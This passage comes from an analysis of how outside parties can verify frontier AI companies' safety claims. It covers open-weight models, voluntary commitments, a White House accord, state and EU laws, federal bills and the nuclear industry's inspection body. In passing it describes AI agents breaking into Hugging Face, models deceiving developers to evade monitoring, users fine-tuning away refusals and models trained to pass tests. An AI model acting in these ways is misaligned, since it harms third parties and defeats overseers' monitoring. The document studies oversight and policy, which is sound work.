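It is harder to tell whether the review was demanding. OpenAI's safety advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. But the outside testing that 日本時事新聞 describes takes place before public release, by which time staff may have been using the model for months. Records of models that failed a review would be useful evidence, because a process that approved every model might be little more than a formality.

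### Models that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can hash the file and compare the hash with that of the file an evaluator tested. Researchers can also repeat the tests on their own computers without asking the company. This makes it easier to connect a test report to an open model than to a closed one, provided the evaluator tested the exact file the company published.

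Following the model after release is much harder. *One Token Is Enough* cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, which found that a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Some of those services may only have been using compressed copies. Outsiders can't audit a copy on a private server this way because they can't query it.

Users can also change their copies, because fine-tuning a model usually takes far less computing than training it from scratch. For example, they could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or leave out any classifiers that the publisher recommends.

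After publishing a model file, a company can't recall it, monitor everyone who uses it or cut off someone who misuses it. Outside testing therefore has to happen before publication, and it should include attempts to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, since some users will try that. Even a thorough test of the published file can't show whether the company is using a stronger, unpublished model internally.

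## What have companies agreed to without being compelled by law?

Nearly all the outside access described so far exists because a company agreed to it. Companies have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, and they have mostly kept the ones to publish documents, though sometimes late. But they have weakened or dropped some promises that would have required time or computing power.

### Promises from 2023 to 2025

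In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased weights and publish a report on each significant new model. Outsiders could directly check only whether the companies published the reports. Google arguably fell short in March 2025, when it opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

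At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Anyone can check whether a framework exists and when it appeared. For example, xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but released it after about six. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and measures its own risks.

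### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its best-known promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments. The policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and the original version included a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that other companies had followed within a few months and that Anthropic's commitments "have held up pretty well". Anthropic's models were then still at the second level of the policy's scale, so the policy had not yet required much of the company.

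The promise required more of Anthropic in May 2025, when the company applied its third level of protection to a new model, Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy, as quoted by Futurism, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That may well be right, but it was already a reason not to make the promise in 2023.

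Anthropic publishes each version of the policy, so outsiders could see these changes. They could not have confirmed that the company was keeping the original promise, since that would have required knowing what it was training and how ready its safeguards were.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, lists what the company says it still does under voluntary agreements, including the Seoul commitments. Anthropic publishes a technical report with each new family of models, and a risk report every three to six months that outside parties review. The risk reports of February and August 2026 roughly fit that schedule. Since December 2025, Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its obligations under California's SB 53 and other rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so Anthropic can weaken it without changing how it complies with the law.

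### Testing by CAISI

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), giving it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly published test results for one model from each company, so the public could confirm that those two tests had taken place.

It is harder to confirm that CAISI tested the same model that customers later received. According to Anthropic's hub, outside evaluators reach the company's models through an interface, while its own staff test them on internal systems. If CAISI also uses an interface, it can't hash the weights itself and would have to compare the model's answers before and after release.

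The federal government has since expanded the arrangement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration hadn't published it by early September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump on 9 September, objected to the secrecy and asked for the framework's release. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because a company could train a model to pass them and a detailed result might help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the basic terms, such as how long before release the government receives a model. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether a company that gave the testers three days kept its promise.

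Since the framework is voluntary, a company can also release a model against the testers' advice or stop taking part.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

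1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

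Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. It couldn't take the other two steps alone, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, calls the access permanent, though Anthropic could still withdraw it.

This promise is easier to check than most because METR can say publicly whether it has the access. It also makes Anthropic's other promises easier to check, since the evaluators' job includes checking whether the company keeps them.

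OpenAI made its own promise the same day, and in November it made narrower arrangements than Anthropic's. Google and Meta had already taken part in METR's risk assessment early in 2026, and they joined a broader promise of outside audits at the end of September. There has been less progress on global coordination. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed an incident hotline that the White House had set up with China. The hotline lets each country report accidents, but it doesn't help either one check the other's reports.

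### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" here means AI, following the president's preferred name for it. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon aren't on the list, although they supply much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

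Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team confirms that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
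3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

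As Mascellino describes these layers, the auditors report to the company's directors, not to the public or the government. No layer includes a count of the company's chips or a record of what ran on them, so an audit could miss a model trained elsewhere.

Outsiders are most likely to notice a violation of the promise about hacking, because the victim may have its own records, as Hugging Face did. It would be much harder for them to discover that an internal team had stopped checking a monitor.

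Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary from Newsroom America, he also called it "almost like a constitution" and praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing". But the accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment, pressure from the White House and perhaps a stricter law later. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had passed an audit might face an ordinary claim for deception, though not for the missing audit itself.

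The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into legislation or regulation, but they are committed to them in the meantime. *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg similarly called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on.

### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026) sets out the commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

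| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a roadmap, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls; try to convene independent directors to review whether it is complying |

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. This could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, although they would then be judging their own work. The standards are also internal, so two companies could both pass an audit even if one had much weaker controls.

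The public will be able to see whether each company announces a roadmap by the end of December. The timetable doesn't require a company to name its auditor or publish its standards, sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, and lists the board meeting only as an aim. OpenAI already has a board committee that oversees safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators, so these deadlines may require little new from them. The accord should make more difference at companies that had no such arrangements.

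### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic had already gone further on its own by the time the task force published these dates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five principles for a federal law and describes what the company was already doing to follow them. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot test a promise that depends on what the company believes.

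Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic wants the time to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision.

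To confirm the delay, an auditor would first need plans from before November showing when Anthropic had meant to start. Otherwise the company could describe an ordinary hold-up, such as a late delivery of chips, as a safety measure. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that aren't obvious. The auditor would also need to check that no large pretraining run was under way.

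A company can keep using its chips during the delay. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), smaller research and development projects continue. If a company set aside 100,000 H100s for a run and postponed it by six weeks, it would free about 100 million chip-hours (100,000 × 42 × 24), more than the 69 million needed for the 10^26-operation run worked out earlier. If the company used those hours for experiments that improved its algorithms, it could recover some of the lost time once the run began. An outsider would need to know how the company used the chips during the delay to learn how much it had slowed progress.

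Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day. But Radar Digital notes that a recovery in technology stocks and the company's inclusion in share indexes also contributed to the rise.

**A pause in releases.** Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. Customers can see whether Anthropic has released a new model, but not whether the classifiers have improved enough to justify ending the pause. The pause doesn't stop Anthropic's own staff from using unreleased models.

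Once Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable. Safety and alignment research can continue if the company considers the model safe for internal use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

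The wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Anthropic describes it as an experiment and may extend it. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, when their training has ended and which research counts as safety work. METR's staff could check these decisions from inside, but anyone else would need the hashes and logs described earlier.

The experiment began weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind reported a similar effect the day before Amodei's essay appeared, crediting self-improvement for the recent leap in its Gemini models.

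Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of capabilities research. An evaluator could confirm this with staff lists and interviews, then check six months later whether the staff who moved were still doing safety work.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. It could reflect a thorough search, poor initial security or both. An auditor could draw a random sample of the fixes, judge how serious each issue was and retry the original attack.

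Anthropic intends to publish updates on the results of these measures and hopes rivals will copy them. One way Amodei encourages this is by asking people who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

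### Which claims the promises cover

The table shows which arrangements in force in late 2026 cover each of the four kinds of claim a verifier might want to confirm. An entry means a company has promised something on the subject, even if nobody has checked it yet.

| | CAISI testing | Evaluators at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | White House accord | Anthropic's November measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
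| **Trained** | Not covered | Training methods | One very large run and selected records | Monitoring during training | Six-week delay |
| **Tested** | Tests before release | Models and the company's own tests | Alignment tests | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | No new promise |
| **Secured** | Not covered | Internal monitoring systems | OpenAI's monitors | Keeping models out of other systems | Better protection of weights; 18,000 fixes |
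| **Released or used** | Models due for release | Internal use and incidents | Some internal-only models | Monitoring during deployment | Release pause; 14-day wait |
| **Who checks** | CAISI | Mainly METR | Four organisations that OpenAI chose | An auditor the company hires | Anthropic, though METR has access |
| **Published** | Some results | Reports, with redactions | Reports, with redactions | A roadmap; audit reports go to the board | Anthropic plans updates |
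| **On a breach** | No legal penalty | METR can report it | Assessors can report some breaches | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |

Companies' promises about training are the least complete. Evaluators may examine a particular run or learn how a company trains its models, but no company has promised to account for all its chips. By early December 2026, no frontier company appeared to have published an independently verified account of its compute. METR reviewed data on Anthropic's training compute that autumn to measure how fast the company's research was moving, not to trace every chip-hour.

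A promise by OpenAI shows why such an account would be useful. In July 2023 the company said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

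Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise because it hadn't published how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or how much the team used. The wording also left room for dispute. If OpenAI's total compute later grew fourfold, 20% of the original amount would be only 5% of the new total, so the company could have kept its promise while giving the team a much smaller share than most people expected. Regular, audited disclosure would have shown both the compute secured and the team's use while the team still existed.

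## What does the law require, and what would pending bills add?

No law required OpenAI to reveal how much compute its safety team received, and none would today. By December 2026, frontier developers had legal duties in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois were due to add theirs at the start of 2027. These laws mostly require companies to report serious accidents and write down how they manage risk. Few give anyone the right to inspect a company.

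### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on firms that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the most burdensome state bills had failed, while those closest to what companies already did had become law.

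California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they give the state some information about models that haven't been released.

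Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is why Dean and Larsen want companies to put their compute disclosures in the framework.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that because companies have most of the expertise, SB 53 relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification, since it sets up no programme of inspections and a company only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and ensure that enough information about serious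 incidents reaches the government.

The definition of an incident is one weak point. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so this provision would not have covered the attack. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI and the state could have disputed whether the agents had done that.

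New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own tests on 20 July, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August. Both periods start only once the company knows what has happened, so either deadline helps little when the company's monitors aren't running. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

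Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE required it, but the requirement met fierce opposition and is not in the law the governor signed. California's senators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

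Massachusetts may be next. In December 2026, a frontier AI provision from the state Senate was still in conference, where negotiators from the two chambers try to agree on one text. CSIS also examined a separate Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, which would follow California in requiring companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power to check for themselves than any of these state laws does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office can demand to see the developer's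 technical documentation, which has to include the compute used in training, the training time and the energy consumed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If the documents are not enough to answer a question, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access through an interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

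The Act doesn't require outside evaluations. A code of practice that companies can sign to help show compliance does call for them, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The larger gap is that the Act applies mainly to models a company places on the European market, so a model it uses only for its own research may not be covered, at least until release.

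### Compute as a legal trigger

All these laws use a count of training operations to decide which models they cover. A company can estimate this count before training starts, and the count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous the model will be. The threshold also spares small firms, since 10^26 operations take about 69 million hours on an H100. CSIS traces the American figure to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023.

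Each developer estimates its own training compute. Since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, a developer might put the same run at 0.8 × 10^26 operations by one method and 1.6 × 10^26 by another. If it relied on the lower figure and filed nothing, a state official would have little reason to notice. The largest companies are probably far enough above the threshold that this doesn't matter, but it could matter for a new competitor.

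Whether a model is covered also depends on which computing counts toward the total. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. If a company spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model would be covered at 1.1 × 10^26. The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which a narrower definition might miss because it is inference.

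A fixed compute threshold covers less as training methods improve. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A 2027 model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations would then match a 2026 model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, but the American laws wouldn't treat the newer one as a frontier model. The FRONTIER text requires the regulator to consider advances in efficiency, but only allows it to raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense if chips become so cheap that harmless models cross it, but lowering it to cover a dangerous model would need a new act of Congress. The EU can move its threshold in either direction and can also designate individual models that fall below it.

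Heavier inference also weakens the trigger. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays below the American threshold even if its owner lets it reason for hours over each problem or runs thousands of copies together. The number of training operations does not indicate what a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident can do.

Revenue and spending tests only partly solve this problem. The FRONTIER text has a large tier for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and a very large tier that starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. As under SB 53, either tier applies only if the company has trained a model above the compute threshold. The tests therefore exempt small companies with large models but don't bring in rich companies whose efficient models fall below the threshold. A rule that applied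 to any company spending $10 billion on AI development, whatever the size of its models, would be harder to escape by training more efficiently.

### Three federal proposals

Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law. CSIS recounts that the Trump administration briefly considered compulsory government review after Anthropic's model Mythos proved able, in April 2026, to find thousands of software flaws, but the order it issued in June made compliance voluntary. The government does have other, less targeted powers. On 12 June it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

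*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals for more systematic oversight. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
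| **Sponsor** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Power to block** | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| **Federal safety standards** | None that bind | Approval before release | Government sets standards that models must meet |
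| **Pace of development** | Not directly covered | Not directly covered | CAISI can limit growth in capabilities or inputs |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July 2026 with Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version. The July text is still useful because it shows how a system of private verifiers might work.

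The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that, under the July text, each very large developer would have to retain a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier would assess the developer continuously and could see unredacted records at any time. This access would be broader than OpenAI has so far given its assessors, and the developer couldn't withdraw it. Each violation would cost up to $1 million per day, so a month-long violation could cost 30 times California's maximum.

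The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company hadn't carried out. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. But the standard for acceptable risk is loose, since a risk counts as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one expected greater medical benefits from it.

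If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for a single violation lasting 90 days, and wilful violations would be a crime.

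The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped criminals carry out 300 separate attacks that each cost $5 million, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no attack would come close to the threshold. The duty to report incidents is much broader. It covers losing control of a model even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

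**The MONITOR Act** is the newest of the three. Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and co-authors say the bill would create a full licensing system in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Under an emergency power, a company can release a model unless an official finds a danger in time. Licensing would instead block the release until someone approves it, so a slow regulator would also hold back harmless models.

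**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a sponsor from each party. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Anthropic has voluntarily granted METR employee-like access, but under this bill companies couldn't refuse such access. Companies would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a direct claim. Violations would carry civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

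The draft is the first bill to directly address pacing. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The drawback is that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs would by then be eight times as large as at signing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have been somewhat quicker, with the main rules due 180 days after enactment and companies' frameworks and first audits due after a year.

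Congress is also considering narrower bills. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The bill would provide information but wouldn't stop any of this research. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill promoted by Rep. Lieu's office would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a model. CSIS had found that newer state bills dropped compulsory shutdowns after SB 1047, so the summer's incidents seem to have revived the idea.

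### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated a confidential draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. They would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

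The drafts differ most over who can act on such a report. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that under that bill the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case against the model. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that nothing requires the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

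Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the draft would override state laws such as SB 53. Hashim does consider its provisions on companies' security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

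There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a government that can stop a model on its own authority can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the Trump administration in mind. But the danger would continue while the lawyers prepared. The agents attacked Hugging Face for six days, and a department might well have taken longer to assemble expert evidence for a judge. The July FRONTIER text is better because it lets the government act first, for a limited time, and then requires it to defend the decision.

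The draft also looks weaker than what Anthropic said it wanted. In June the company proposed testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse a release. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft represents those June proposals. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

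### Why a mandate can lack force

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make testing by CAISI compulsory before a model's release. Khan (2026) analyzed the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and found two reasons why it might not be much stricter than the current voluntary tests. CAISI couldn't block a model, whatever it found, and if it didn't finish testing by a deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

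With a deadline like that, the rule works only if the agency has enough staff to finish on time. Suppose the law allows 60 days and CAISI has one team that needs 45 days for each model. If two companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first on day 45 and the second on day 90, a month after the second company was free to release. This could happen without any coordination, since companies often release competing models within weeks of each other.

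CAISI is small for such a task. Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put its budget at $15 million a year and proposed raising it to $100 million and letting it pay experts more than the usual federal scale. The current budget is about 37 times METR's bill for AI models in the Hugging Face investigation, but it also has to cover salaries. The SAFE AI Act would depend on this funding more than the other two proposals would, because under it the government would do the testing itself.

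Khan nevertheless suspects that government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier companies. Placing six evaluators in each, the number METR has at Anthropic, would take about 30 people, which is manageable, although the companies would be trying to hire the same people.

A rule also needs terms clear enough to apply. OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and would require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself, though there is no agreed way to measure that progress. Khan cites a precedent from cybersecurity, a law Congress passed in 2022 requiring companies to report critical cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents count.

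Annual audits can also be weak. Under OpenAI's proposal, the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework would pass easily. The auditor wouldn't check whether the company's public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions. The usefulness of the Illinois audits from 2028 will also depend on what auditors check. The July FRONTIER text would partly address the problem of vague frameworks by having the regulator set minimum requirements for every framework.

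A bill can also leave a gap in regulation if it cancels state laws as soon as it passes, because CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace them. Khan warns that companies could be subject to neither the state laws nor the tests during those years. The three current bills avoid this by keeping stronger state laws in force. Anthropic's draft would risk such a gap, as did the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

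### Which laws verify compute?

None of these laws requires anyone to check how a company uses its compute. The three American state laws use a count of training operations to determine which companies are covered, and each company supplies its own count. Companies don't have to tell the state how many chips they have or what share of them they use for research.

The EU comes closest. Companies have to record the compute used for each covered model, and the Commission could compare that record with the training time and energy use in the same file. A run that supposedly took 10^25 operations but used enough electricity for 10^26 would stand out. But these powers concern particular models and their documentation, and don't give the Commission a list of a company's chips. It could therefore confirm the figure for a declared run but still miss an undeclared one.

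President Biden's 2023 order required companies to self-report to the Commerce Department the location and computing power of any cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047 would have applied to cloud providers, but no later state law has included such a provision.

The July text of the federal FRONTIER proposal would give verifiers access to a company's records at any time, which could include its compute logs. But the verifiers would judge how well the company controlled risk, so they would have no duty to check those logs against chip deliveries or electricity bills. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to requiring such checks, because its limits on what goes into developing a model could include a cap on research compute. To enforce that cap, CAISI would need a complete count of the company's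 chips and a log of what each one did, and no law yet requires a company to keep either.

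## What happened when other industries built inspection before or after the law?

US nuclear operators set up their own inspection body within a year of a serious accident, and it still works alongside a federal regulator. Electricity companies followed voluntary rules for decades before Congress made them compulsory. Bank examiners have long had legal powers but have failed to prevent some large collapses. The Pentagon ordered outside checks of its contractors, then suspended them before they became compulsory.

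### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. That December, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept its own inspectors. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), part of an official inquiry, examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

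At the time of the inquiry, an INPO team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. An inspection took five to six weeks, two of them on site. The team studied how people ran and maintained the plant, and watched operators respond to simulated emergencies.

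INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, at a private meeting, its president revealed every grade to the chief executives of all 26 utilities, and any chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why there and then. The public never saw the grades, but INPO told the NRC about serious problems.

The utilities pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million for each of the 66 sites. INPO pays industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect, something government agencies often can't do.

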